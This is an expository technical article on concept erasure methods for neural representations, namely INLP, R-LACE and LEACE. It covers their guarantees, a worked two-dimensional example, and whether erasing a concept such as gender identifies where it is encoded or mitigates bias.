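# Concept erasure, concept identification and bias mitigation: what removing a concept from a representation shows

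## How a concept is erased from a representation

Concept erasure is a family of methods in machine learning. They edit the vectors that a model computes, so that predictors of some stated kind can no longer recover a chosen property of the input from them. The property may be the gender of the person a text is about, or the part of speech of a word. People want this for two reasons. A company that sorts job applications by machine may want a classifier with no access to the applicant's gender. And a researcher who wonders whether a language model relies on parts of speech can delete that information and see how much worse the model gets. (Some work on image generators also goes by the name "concept erasure". It stops a generator from drawing a given subject, and it is a different technique.)

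An input's *representation* is the vector of numbers that a model computes for it. For example, the standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can turn a whole paragraph into a vector of 768 numbers. Training sets these numbers without anyone assigning them individual meanings, so researchers have to find out afterwards what information they carry.

The running example comes from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which used 393,423 short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had scraped from the web. Each biography is labelled with the person's gender, recorded as one of two values, and one of 28 professions. A classifier has to predict the profession from BERT's representation of the biography, and the experimenters want it to do so without using gender. Gender is the *concept* here, meaning a labelled property of the inputs, which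 the mathematics treats as a variable Z. An eraser has access to the concept only through these labels, so if the labels are crude, what it erases is crude in the same way.

To find out whether a representation encodes gender, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the concept from the vectors alone. Most probes in this literature are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector x by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the score w·x + b. The weights w define a direction in the space of representations, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it. Two biographies get the same score if their vectors differ only in directions perpendicular to w.

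That picture suggests a way to stop the probe from detecting gender. If u is the arrow scaled to length one, then x − (x·u)u is the representation x with its component along u removed. After this operation, called an orthogonal projection, each vector still has 768 numbers, but all the edited vectors lie in a flat space with one dimension fewer. An eraser can also remove several directions at once, which together span a *subspace*. Most linear erasers rely on the hope that some subspace contains all the gender information in the representations. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) calls this the linear bias subspace hypothesis. If it holds, gender can be erased by finding this concept subspace and projecting it out.

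Three claims about such an experiment are easy to confuse but need separate evidence. The claim of *erasure* is that no predictor in a stated class can predict gender from the edited vectors better than a constant guess. The claim of *identification* is that the removed part is where the representation encoded gender. The claim of *bias mitigation* is that a profession classifier running on the edited vectors treats women and men more alike, by some stated measure of fairness. A probe can test erasure directly. Identification needs a further argument, because showing that gender is gone does not by itself show where it was encoded. A probe is even weaker evidence about bias, which depends on how the profession classifier uses the edited vectors.

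### Linear guardedness

A definition of erasure should not depend on one particular probe, because another probe might predict the concept where the first failed. *Null It Out* calls a set of vectors guarded for a concept, with respect to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in the class predicts the concept better than always choosing the most common label. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces accuracy with expected loss, the average penalty that training tries to minimise. It says that representations X *linearly guard* a concept Z if, for every loss that is convex in the prediction, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. Squared error and logistic loss are both convex, so the definition covers the usual ways of fitting a linear probe.

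The change from accuracy to loss matters because data can be linearly guarded in the sense of Belrose and colleagues but not in the earlier sense. Suppose a representation is a single number, three women have the values −2, 1 and 1, and three men have 2, −1 and −1. The rule "positive means woman" gets four of the six right, where a constant guess gets three. But both groups average zero, so a linear probe fitted by squared error or logistic loss will give everyone the same score. He, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when group means are equal, a linear score can still be informative by measures based on how it ranks people. From here on, "linearly guarded" has the loss-based meaning.

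Belrose and colleagues prove that, under this definition, X linearly guards Z if and only if every group has the same mean representation. In the biographies example, gender is linearly guarded exactly when the average vector for the women equals the average vector for the men.

A short proof that equal means are enough uses Jensen's inequality, the fact that the average of a convex function's values is never below the function's value at the average. Let η(x) = b + Mx be any linear predictor, where M is a matrix of weights, let L be a convex loss, and let μ be the mean of all the representations.

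1. Within the group whose label is z, Jensen's inequality gives E[L(η(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[η(X) | Z = z], z). The average loss in the group is at least the loss on the group's average prediction.
2. Because η is linear, the group's average prediction is the prediction at the group's average: b + M·E[X | Z = z].
3. By assumption every group has the mean μ, so the average prediction is b + Mμ in every group.
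4. Averaging over the groups gives E[L(η(X), Z)] ≥ E[L(b + Mμ, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs b + Mμ for every input. So no linear predictor can have a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

The other half of the theorem is that when group means differ, a linear probe can always achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. In the case of two groups, let Z be 1 for women and 0 for men, let p be the share of women, and let δ be the mean vector of the women minus that of the men. Suppose a logistic probe starts with all weights at zero and predicts p for everyone, which is the best constant guess. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is then p·E[X] − E[ZX], which is minus the covariance of X and Z and equals −p(1 − p)δ. Unless δ is zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss below that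 of the constant guess. Belrose and colleagues use the same kind of first-order argument for any number of groups.

The theorem is most useful when stated in terms of the covariance in that slope. The matrix Σ_XZ contains the covariances between the coordinates of the representation and the labels. The group means are equal exactly when Σ_XZ = 0. This condition also makes the average output of every linear predictor equal across groups, which is a linear version of the fairness criterion called statistical parity. If an eraser is an affine map r(x) = Ax + c, with a matrix A and a constant vector c, the covariance of r(X) with the labels is AΣ_XZ, so the eraser produces linearly guarded vectors exactly when AΣ_XZ = 0. For a concept with two values, Σ_XZ reduces to the single vector δ, and the condition becomes Aδ = 0.

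That is a very weak requirement. It requires removing one direction out of 768, but does not constrain the other 767 or where the map should put what is left. A matrix of zeros satisfies it. An eraser therefore needs another principle for choosing A, and the four methods below differ mainly in that principle.

### Four linear erasers

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) briefly traces the history of erasure methods. The first projected out hand-picked gender directions. Later methods used repeated probing, then a game against an adversary, and then a closed-form solution. The guarantees became stronger with each step.

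In a word embedding, each word has one fixed vector. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional vectors that word2vec had learned from Google News. Their method uses no labelled dataset or probe, only ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. The ten difference vectors point in different directions, partly because the words have other uses (*man* can be an exclamation, and *grandfather* can be a verb). The method therefore takes the principal components of the differences, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, ordered by how much variance each explains. The top component explained most of the variance, and far more than any other, so Bolukbasi and colleagues took it as the gender direction g.

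The method then makes two edits. *Neutralize* applies to words that should have no gender, such as *nurse* or *babysit*. It subtracts each vector's component along the gender direction g and rescales the result to length one, so w becomes (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖. *Equalize* applies to pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. It replaces their components perpendicular to g with the average of the two, and places the words at equal distances on opposite sides along g. After both edits, *babysit* is exactly as far from *grandmother* as from *grandfather*. Equalizing also removes legitimate differences between paired words, such as the fact that people say *grandfather a regulation* but not *grandmother a regulation*. A milder option, *Soften*, therefore gives up some of the symmetry to keep the vectors closer to the originals.

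This edit deliberately leaves gender in words like *queen*, so it is more selective than the edits later erasers make. It guarantees only that neutral words have no component along g and are equidistant from the members of each equalized pair. It does not force stereotypically female and stereotypically male words to have the same mean vector afterwards, and by the theorem above, a linear probe can tell the two groups apart whenever their means differ.

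Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, the method of *Null It Out*, lets probes find the directions. It needs labelled examples and repeats a short loop:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the current vectors, and call its weights w.
2. Project out the probe's direction: replace every x with x − (x·w)w / ‖w‖². The vectors that w sends to zero form its nullspace, hence the name.
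3. Train a fresh probe on the edited vectors and go round again, until a probe does no better than naming the most common label.

One round is seldom enough, because several directions may each be partly correlated with gender, and a new probe can still predict gender from those that remain. Each new probe's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single orthogonal projection that removes one dimension per round when the concept has two values. For BERT's representations of the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes, each on people from one randomly chosen profession, because a probe may fail to predict gender across the whole dataset but still predict it among, say, nurses.

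Learning the directions removes much more gender information than picking them by hand. In an experiment on a different set of embeddings, GloVe word vectors, *Null It Out* labelled words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the *he*–*she* direction. A linear classifier at first separated the two groups perfectly. It still reached 80.7% accuracy after the removal of ten directions taken from the hand-picked word pairs of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but only 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP instead. Although the labels came from a single direction, the information was recoverable from many others, including some that the ten word pairs did not cover.

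INLP removes more dimensions than necessary, though. Each round removes the direction that best predicts the concept, which is generally not the direction along which the group means differ, and the theorem requires removing only the latter. Belrose and colleagues applied INLP to parts of speech in BERT, with 18 tags. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. Their own method needed to remove only 17, because with 18 tags, 17 differences between group means determine all the others. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* had already proved that, for linear regression, INLP does not in general find the smallest set of directions whose removal makes prediction impossible.

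The remedy in that paper, R-LACE, chooses the projection and the predictor against each other. Fix in advance the number k of dimensions to remove. Let θ be the weights of a linear predictor and Q an orthogonal projection that removes k dimensions. The method looks for the solution of

min over θ, max over Q, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀQxₙ)).

Here xₙ is the representation of the nth example, yₙ is its concept label, and ℓ is the loss. The function g⁻¹ turns the linear score into a prediction. It leaves the score unchanged for regression and converts it to a probability for logistic regression. The predictor is chosen to lower the loss, while the projection is chosen to raise it. INLP instead fits only the predictor at each step and removes the direction it finds, without checking whether removing another direction would have hurt prediction more.

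For linear regression the game has an exact solution. The projection removes the single direction of covariance between the representations and the label, after which the predictor can do no better than guess the average. Logistic regression has no such formula, and searching for a solution step by step is hard because the set of allowed Q is not convex (the average of two projections is usually not a projection). R-LACE (the R stands for "relaxed") therefore enlarges the set to its convex hull, the Fantope, which consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on θ to lower the loss and a gradient step on Q to raise it, after which it moves Q to the nearest point of the Fantope. Ravfogel and colleagues advise choosing the smallest k that removes the concept, to damage the representations as little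 as possible.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does without the search. Belrose and colleagues asked which affine map changes the representations least, in mean squared distance, among all those that satisfy AΣ_XZ = 0. The answer is a formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The symbols are as follows.

- x is a representation and μ the mean of all representations.
- W is the whitening matrix. It is the (pseudo)inverse of the square root of Σ_XX, the covariance matrix of the representations. Multiplying by W rescales the data so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one.
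- W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes the whitening. If the representations vary in every direction it is the ordinary inverse.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, the directions in whitened space that correlate with the concept. For gender this is one line, the line through Wδ.

Read from right to left, the formula centres the representation, whitens it, picks out the component along the concept directions, converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. The matrix of the map is A = I − W⁺PW, where I is the identity matrix. P projects onto the span of the columns of WΣ_XZ, so it leaves WΣ_XZ unchanged. Therefore AΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁺WΣ_XZ = 0, which shows that the result is linearly guarded.

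LEACE works in whitened space because the best eraser is generally an oblique projection, which moves points along δ into a space that is not perpendicular to δ. Earlier work had inferred that erasers should be orthogonal projections, which send each point to the nearest point of a given flat space. But guardedness fixes only what the map must send to zero, so LEACE is free to choose the space the results lie in. The method can be thought of as a separate regression for each coordinate: from all the linear combinations of the data that are uncorrelated with the concept, take the one that best reconstructs the original coordinate. Because each coordinate has its own problem, weighting the coordinates differently doesn't change the solution, and the same map is optimal for every measure of distance that comes from an inner product.

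A common way to suppress a behaviour in generative models is to subtract from an internal vector its component along the difference of two group means. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove that this orthogonal projection coincides with LEACE when the data have mean zero and are already white, though real representations are rarely white.

Belrose and colleagues applied each eraser to the biography representations, then fitted logistic probes to predict gender. Only LEACE reduced accuracy to chance with a small edit, though R-LACE came close and INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster. He and colleagues point out that its guarantee is limited because the formula uses means and covariances estimated from a sample. The group means are therefore exactly equal on that sample but only approximately equal on new biographies.

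### An example in two dimensions

The difference between the erasers is easiest to see with representations of two numbers, (a, b). Suppose half of the biographies are of women, with mean (0.5, 0), and half are of men, with mean (−0.5, 0). Suppose also that, over the whole dataset, a has variance 2, b has variance 1, and their covariance is 1, so Σ_XX = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. This example is a variant of one in the appendix to *LEACE*.

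The group means differ only in a, and δ = (1, 0). An eraser has to send that vector to zero. The orthogonal way is to delete the first coordinate:

(a, b) → (0, b).

Both groups now have mean (0, 0), so gender is linearly guarded. The edit moves each point by |a|, and the mean squared change is the variance of a, which is 2. The regression form of R-LACE gives the same answer because (1, 0) is the direction of covariance with the label.

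LEACE also gives up a, but it fills the gap with the best guess at a that b allows. The slope of a regression of a on b is their covariance divided by the variance of b, which is 1, so the best linear guess at a is simply b:

(a, b) → (b, b).

Both groups again have mean (0, 0), and the same guarantee holds. Each point now moves by |a − b|. The mean squared change is the variance of a − b, which is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, or half as much as before.

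The formula gives the same result. The whitening matrix is W = (1/√5)·[[2, −1], [−1, 3]], and its inverse is W⁺ = (1/√5)·[[3, 1], [1, 2]]. Whitening turns δ into the unit vector (2, −1)/√5, and P is the projection onto the line through that vector. Multiplying the matrices gives W⁺PW = [[1, −1], [0, 0]]. With μ = (0, 0), LEACE subtracts (a − b, 0) from (a, b), which leaves (b, b).

INLP does worse here. A probe fitted to the original data by least squares has weights proportional to (1, −1), so it scores people by a − b. The coordinate b has the same average for both genders, so a linear probe can't use it alone to predict gender, but b moves together with a. Subtracting b therefore removes noise from a, reducing the variance from 2 to 1 while keeping the gap of 1 between the groups. INLP projects out the direction (1, −1), which sends (a, b) to ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2). The group means are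 now (0.25, 0.25) and (−0.25, −0.25), which still differ, so gender is not yet guarded. The next probe finds the direction (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves (0, 0) for everybody, which removes gender along with everything else. In a representation with hundreds of dimensions, a couple of unnecessary removals do much less damage, but this is how INLP comes to remove hundreds of directions.

An eraser that can use each person's label can change the representations less than LEACE does. Belrose and colleagues derive such an edit, called "oracle" LEACE. In this example, it shifts every woman's representation by (−0.5, 0) and every man's by (0.5, 0), which equalises the means with a mean squared change of only 0.25. But it requires the gender of each person whose biography it edits, and a deployed system usually lacks that label or should not use it.

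| Eraser | What (a, b) becomes | Mean squared change | Linearly guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2) | 0.5 | No |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| Orthogonal projection, R-LACE for regression | (0, b) | 2 | Yes |
| LEACE | (b, b) | 1 | Yes |
| Oracle LEACE | (a − 0.5, b) for women, (a + 0.5, b) for men | 0.25 | Yes |

The outputs (0, b) and (b, b) contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other. A new classifier trained on either could do equally well. LEACE's smaller edit helps when the vectors go back into a network whose later layers are already trained. Those layers were trained with a in the first coordinate, and b is a better substitute for a than zero is.

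## The argument that erasing a concept identifies it

A guarantee of linear guardedness describes what predictors can no longer do. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) further concludes from a successful erasure that the eraser has found the concept. In its example, a model represents each laptop in a collection as a vector, and each laptop has a colour label of grey, silver, black or white. A good representation should encode the colour, along with properties such as size and manufacturer. If an eraser r edits the vectors so that they no longer predict the colour but still predict everything else about the laptops, then according to the paper it is reasonable to argue that r has "meaningfully identified" the concept of colour within the representation space.

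The idea that a concept has a location in a space comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. He treats objects as points in a space whose dimensions might be colour, size and shape, and a concept as a convex region of that space. Ravfogel and colleagues consider only linear subspaces, which are one kind of convex region, and hope that the geometry of the eraser will reveal the structure of the concept.

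In the laptop example, the four colours have four average vectors, so a linear eraser may have to remove up to three directions to make the averages equal. But if the averages for black, grey, silver and white laptops lay on one straight line, in that order, removing a single direction would be enough. This would suggest that the model represents laptop colour as a scale from dark to light.

The paper connects identification to bias mitigation in one sentence. People may want to find the gender information in word vectors and remove it, and the paper's experiments try to do this. The paper claims only that identification is "related to" bias mitigation, and it warns practitioners not to treat its method as a solution to bias in neural models.

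### The premises

The argument is only a few lines long in the paper, and some of what it needs is left unsaid. Written out for the laptops, it has four premises:

1. The predictors in the experiment cannot recover colour from the edited vectors. (Stated.)
2. The edited vectors keep the other information that the original vectors carried. (Stated.)
3. The failure to recover colour extends to predictors and laptops that were not in the experiment. (Assumed in the introduction.)
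4. Removing some quite different part of the representation would not have worked as well. (Assumed.)

The conclusion is that the part the eraser removed is where the representation encodes colour.

The argument requires other information to survive because erasing a concept is otherwise trivial. Ravfogel and colleagues note that replacing every vector with zeros also removes the concept, but this doesn't show where the concept was. When they erased gender, they checked in two ways that other information survived. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation between the ratings and the similarity of the word vectors was 0.400 before the edit and between 0.387 and 0.396 after it. On the biographies, a linear classifier predicted the profession with 76.9% accuracy before the edit and 74.2% after it. These tests rule out the wholesale loss of other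 information, but they cover only a small part of it.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues find an inherent trade-off between removing a concept thoroughly, which they call completeness, and leaving the rest of the representation intact, which they call selectivity. An experimenter therefore has to report both, since an eraser can do well on one at the expense of the other.

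*Kernelized Concept Erasure* later makes the assumption about untested predictors explicit. A kernel lets a linear method work with nonlinear features of the vectors, such as products of their coordinates. The paper hypothesises that there is one right kernel, and that erasing gender in its feature space would prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering gender. The experiments went against this, because other nonlinear predictors still recovered gender. The paper's conclusion describes the hypothesis as the claim that a unique kernel "exhaustively identifies" the concept. So the paper too treats a failure to hide the concept from every predictor as a failure to identify it fully.

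The introduction doesn't support the last premise, that removing any other part would have worked less well. Without that premise, the argument shows at most that the eraser has found *a* part of the representation whose removal hides the concept.

### What erasure adds to probing

The argument is strongest when erasure is compared with probing. A successful probe shows that some direction is sufficient for predicting gender. It does not show how much gender information lies in other directions, and there may be a great deal.

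Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, measured this on BERT's representations of the biographies. They define the *retention* of a subspace as the accuracy of a probe for the concept given only the part of each vector inside the subspace, and *leakage* as the accuracy of a probe given only what is left after the subspace is removed. They compared the subspace given by the weights of a logistic probe with the subspace that LEACE removes, and used separate data to find the subspaces, train the probes and score them. Both gender subspaces had the best possible retention, matching a probe on the whole representation, so retention did not distinguish them. But the logistic probe's subspace leaked heavily, whereas LEACE's leakage was close to the accuracy of a constant guess.

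Linear erasure also works against more predictors than anyone could train. By the theorem on linear guardedness, if the group means are equal, no linear predictor can predict the concept better than a constant one.

Plausible candidates can also fail this test. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues compared their own method on GloVe word vectors with removing the principal components of differences such as *she* minus *he*, the directions a person would naturally call gender. Removing as many as ten of these components did not significantly change how well a linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words.

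### How many directions gender needs

Erasure can locate gender in a subspace only if a suitable subspace exists. Bolukbasi and colleagues chose a single direction but allowed that the gender subspace might have more dimensions. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, pointed out that earlier work had assumed the subspace was linear without testing it. There is no obvious reason why a complicated social phenomenon should occupy a linear subspace.

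Vargas and Cotterell tested whether a linear subspace captures gender bias by building a nonlinear version of Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, using five different kernels and mixtures of them. If gender bias had a curved shape that the linear method missed, the nonlinear method should have reduced bias further. Instead, the two performed about equally on tests of word associations, stereotyped professions and indirect bias, and preserved word similarities equally well. Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures much of the gender bias in word embeddings. This conclusion is too weak to support the identification argument, because a method can lower bias scores as much as any other method and still leave gender recoverable.

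The hypothesis has grown stronger over time. Bolukbasi and colleagues meant their subspace to capture *most* of the gender bias, but *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* describes a subspace that contains the gender information *fully*. Taken literally, the stronger version is true of any representation, because the whole space is a subspace of itself and contains everything. It is interesting only if the subspace is small enough that removing it leaves the rest of the representation intact, so the number of dimensions matters a great deal.

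In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues wrote in *Null It Out* that "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace, because INLP kept finding new directions that predicted gender. Two years later, three of the same authors concluded instead, in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, that neutralising a single dimension is enough to remove gender, at least for linear predictors. After R-LACE had removed one dimension from the GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words was almost down to chance (50%), and removing more dimensions brought no real improvement. INLP had still not reached chance after removing 20.

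Both sets of observations are correct. The mistake was to treat the number of directions that *predict* gender as the number an eraser has to *remove*. Suppose the vectors have 100 coordinates, and women's average is slightly higher than men's by the same amount on each of them. Each of the 100 perpendicular coordinate directions then predicts gender a little. But the difference between the two averages is a multiple of the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so projecting out that one direction makes the averages equal on all 100 coordinates.

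*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) supports the revised view with a different method. With a single projection, Mean Projection guarded gender about as well as INLP did over several rounds. It also disturbed the rest of the space less, measured by changes in the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. Most of INLP's effects appeared only after the vectors were already linearly guarded, so they are very unlikely to have come from removing linear gender information.

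The SimLex-999 scores also suggest that INLP removes more than gender. In *Null It Out*, 35 rounds of INLP raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489. Removing one dimension with R-LACE barely changed it, from 0.399 to 0.392. If removing gender were enough to improve the vectors, R-LACE should have improved them too. It seems more likely that INLP's additional directions contained something else that affects word similarity, in which case it would be wrong to call the whole INLP subspace "the gender subspace".

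However, this result is weaker evidence than it may seem that GloVe encodes gender simply. Two labels give two group means, and removing the direction of the difference between them always produces linear guardedness. This would be true even if the experimenters had labelled the words by tossing a coin. Algebra does not guarantee the fall in *accuracy* to about 50%, because equal means ensure only that a linear classifier cannot lower its expected loss by using the representation. Since two means always give a single difference, the eraser of a two-valued concept can reveal little about the concept's structure. Learning about structure this way requires a concept like laptop colour, whose group means could be arranged in more than one way.

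### Erasing glasses from photographs

Ravfogel and colleagues also ran R-LACE on photographs of faces, because people can look at a direction in image space and see whether it is the right one, which they can't do with GloVe. They shrank the images to 50 by 50 greyscale pixels and treated each as a vector of 2,500 brightness values, without using a neural network. The concepts were glasses, smile, moustache, beard, baldness and hat. For every concept, removing one dimension brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of that from always guessing the more common label.

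The edits were where one would expect. Erasing "smile" blurred the area around the mouth. Erasing "glasses" darkened the area around the eyes, so that everyone appeared to be wearing sunglasses. This still erases the concept, because a classifier cannot pick out the people with glasses if everyone seems to have them.

This demonstration is the most intuitive evidence that an eraser can locate a concept, and it has a simple explanation. An orthogonal projection that removes one direction can equalise two group means only if that direction is the difference between them. So the direction for "glasses" must be close to the average face with glasses minus the average face without, and a picture of that difference will look like glasses. The demonstration shows that the difference between group means can be meaningful when each coordinate is a pixel with a known position. It does not show whether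 the difference is equally meaningful when a network has learned the coordinates.

### Four meanings of "identified"

"The eraser identified gender" can mean at least four things:

- gender is *decodable* from the removed subspace;
- gender is *contained* in it, meaning decodable from inside and not from outside;
- the subspace is *isolated* from other concepts;
- the model *uses* the subspace when it produces its output.

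Two groups have proposed measurements that cover the first three. Naowarat and colleagues train probes. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, instead calculate how much information each part of the representation carries about the words the language model would produce next. The two groups ask very similar questions but use different terms, and they mean different things by "containment".

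| Question about the subspace | Naowarat and colleagues | Guerner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is the concept recoverable from inside? | Retention | Encapsulation |
| Is it recoverable from what is left outside? | Leakage | Erasure |
| Is the inside free of other information? | Purity | Containment |
| Does removal damage other information? | Interference | Stability |

Erasure directly tests only the leakage question. Even if the remainder contains no linear information about gender, the removed part may not contain all the linear information that was in the full vector. In the two-dimensional example above, women and men differ on average only in the coordinate a, so deleting a guards gender. A least-squares probe on b alone explains none of the variance in the labels, and a probe on a alone explains one eighth of it. A probe on both explains a quarter, because subtracting b cancels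 some of the noise in a.

LEACE does better. In the same example it subtracts (a − b, 0), which explains the full quarter by itself. The same is true of least-squares probes in general, because the best one depends on the whitened vector only through its component along the concept directions, which is the component LEACE subtracts. This is consistent with the high retention that Naowarat and colleagues measured. So LEACE can support the claim that, for linear predictors, gender is contained in a subspace.

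Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find one direction for verb number (singular or plural) in GPT-2 large, a language model from 2019. They measured the information about number using the model's own predictions. Removing the direction eliminated 78% of this information, but the direction alone carried only 52% of it. For Llama 2, a larger model from 2023, the figures were 76% and 55%. A subspace that seems complete when tested with a linear probe may therefore be incomplete when measured by the model's predictions.

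The evidence only partly supports isolation. Checking that other information survives erasure measures interference. Experimenters rarely measure purity, which is easy to achieve when the subspace is tiny. The gender subspaces of Naowarat and colleagues revealed little about a person's profession, but one number could hardly distinguish 28 professions anyway. The profession subspaces were less well separated from gender. Probes could partly predict gender from them, and erasing the one found by LEACE made gender harder to predict from the rest of the representation. The gender subspace was therefore isolated from profession only in a weak sense.

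Erasure by itself provides no evidence that the model uses what the eraser removed. A probe can find gender in a vector, and an eraser can remove it, even if no later layer of the network responds to it. To test whether the model uses the information, an experimenter has to put the edited vectors back into the model and see whether its output changes. Bias mitigation depends on this fourth meaning more than on the other three, because removing a subspace that a profession classifier never relied on will not change how the classifier treats women and men.

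## The objection that many subspaces pass the same test

The last premise of the identification argument is that removing a quite different part of the representation would not also have hidden the concept. For linear erasers, algebra shows that this premise is partly true. When a concept has two values, every successful linear eraser removes the same direction. But erasers can differ in how much of that direction they remove from each vector, and they can also remove any number of other directions.

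### What successful erasers have in common

δ is again the average vector for the women minus the average for the men. A linear map x → Ax makes gender linearly guarded exactly when Aδ = 0. For BERT's 768-number vectors, A has 589,824 entries and the condition imposes 768 equations, which leaves 589,056 degrees of freedom. Belrose and colleagues remark that the condition is "far from identifying unique values" for the map, and that any weighted sum of matrices that meet the condition also meets it. When they applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at some layers of some models grew without limit. Mixing LEACE's matrix with that of the orthogonal projection fixed this, and the mixture still satisfied the condition.

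Most of those degrees of freedom belong to maps that change the representation far more than anyone would want. The interesting case is the most limited kind of eraser, which moves vectors along a single direction.

1. Such a map differs from the identity matrix I by a matrix of rank one, so A = I − cvᵀ for some vectors c and v. It turns x into x − (v·x)c.
2. The condition Aδ = 0 then becomes δ = (v·δ)c, so c must point along δ.
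3. Only the product cvᵀ matters, so we can rescale the two vectors until c = δ. The condition is now v·δ = 1.

Every eraser of this kind therefore has the form

x → x − (v·x)δ, with v·δ = 1.

Adding a constant vector changes nothing important. The map is always a projection, because the edited vector has a score v·x of zero and applying the map again does not change it.

The eraser moves each biography in the direction δ, which the data determine completely. How far it moves a biography depends on the score v·x, which serves as a measure of how much gender the vector x contains. The weights v are 768 numbers that must satisfy one equation, so 767 of them can be chosen freely.

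Ravfogel and colleagues describe linear erasure as identifying a concept subspace and neutralising it with an orthogonal projection. If the projection must be orthogonal, the problem with two labels has a unique smallest solution, because v must then be parallel to δ. This uniqueness depends on the projection being orthogonal, which linear guardedness does not require.

### The score that erasure leaves open

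For every v with v·δ = 1, the women's average score is one unit above the men's. The candidates differ in how much the score varies overall. If p is the share of women and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations, the score has variance vᵀΣv, and its covariance with the label is p(1 − p). A least-squares prediction of gender from the score alone therefore explains a fraction p(1 − p)/(vᵀΣv) of the variance in the labels.

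That fraction can be arbitrarily small. In the two-dimensional example above, δ is (1, 0), so any v = (1, t) is allowed, and the eraser turns (a, b) into (−tb, b). The orthogonal projection has t = 0 and LEACE has t = −1. With t = 9, the score is a + 9b, which has variance 101 and explains about 0.25% of the variance in gender. This eraser subtracts a quantity almost uncorrelated with gender, yet gender is linearly guarded afterwards, so successful erasure does not guarantee that the removed part contains the concept.

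Training more linear probes on the edited vectors won't reveal the bad choice. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections send the same vectors to zero, a linear model newly trained on the output of either will make identical predictions, provided that the loss has a unique minimum and training puts no penalty on large weights. This is because an invertible linear map turns one projection's output into the other's, and a new model can absorb that map into its weights. A new gender probe or profession classifier therefore does exactly as well with (−9b, b) as with (0, b) or (b, b).

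The choice of v does matter when training penalises large weights or when the later layers stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues saw this when they removed part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an orthogonal eraser that also removes the directions in which the representation covaries with the labels.

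Holsteg and colleagues use the freedom in v to build an eraser called SPLICE, which removes all covariance between the representations and a concept such as gender while exactly preserving their covariance with a task label such as profession. To do this, the score v·x in the formula above must be uncorrelated with profession. LEACE has no such requirement. Its weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, like those of a least-squares gender probe, so signs that somebody is a nurse can raise the score if most nurses in the data are women. The two erasers guard gender equally well, but only LEACE can treat occupational cues as part of the gender information.

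### Measuring a concept and changing it

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) reaches a similar distinction from a different starting point, the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text so far into a vector λ. It also has a vector γ for every word it might produce, and the dot product λ·γ determines how probable each word is.

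A concept such as male–female then has two directions. The first, which *measures* the concept, comes from differences between word vectors, such as *queen* minus *king*. Its dot product with a text's vector λ is a positive multiple of the log-odds of *queen* against *king* as the next word. The second, which is used to *intervene* on the concept, comes from differences between the vectors of texts that differ only in gender. Adding it to λ makes *queen* more likely relative to *king* without affecting concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

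Converting a concept's direction between the word vectors and the text vectors requires an inner product, which is a rule for lengths and angles, and training does not determine one. If we multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and all the text vectors by its inverse transpose, every probability stays the same, but the angles can change. Park and colleagues therefore add the requirement that independent concepts be perpendicular. This still leaves as many free parameters as the vectors have dimensions, and they know of no principle for setting them. A simple choice worked well on LLaMA-2. For the prompt "Long live the", moving the text vector λ along the computed direction removed *king* from the five most likely next words and put *queen* first.

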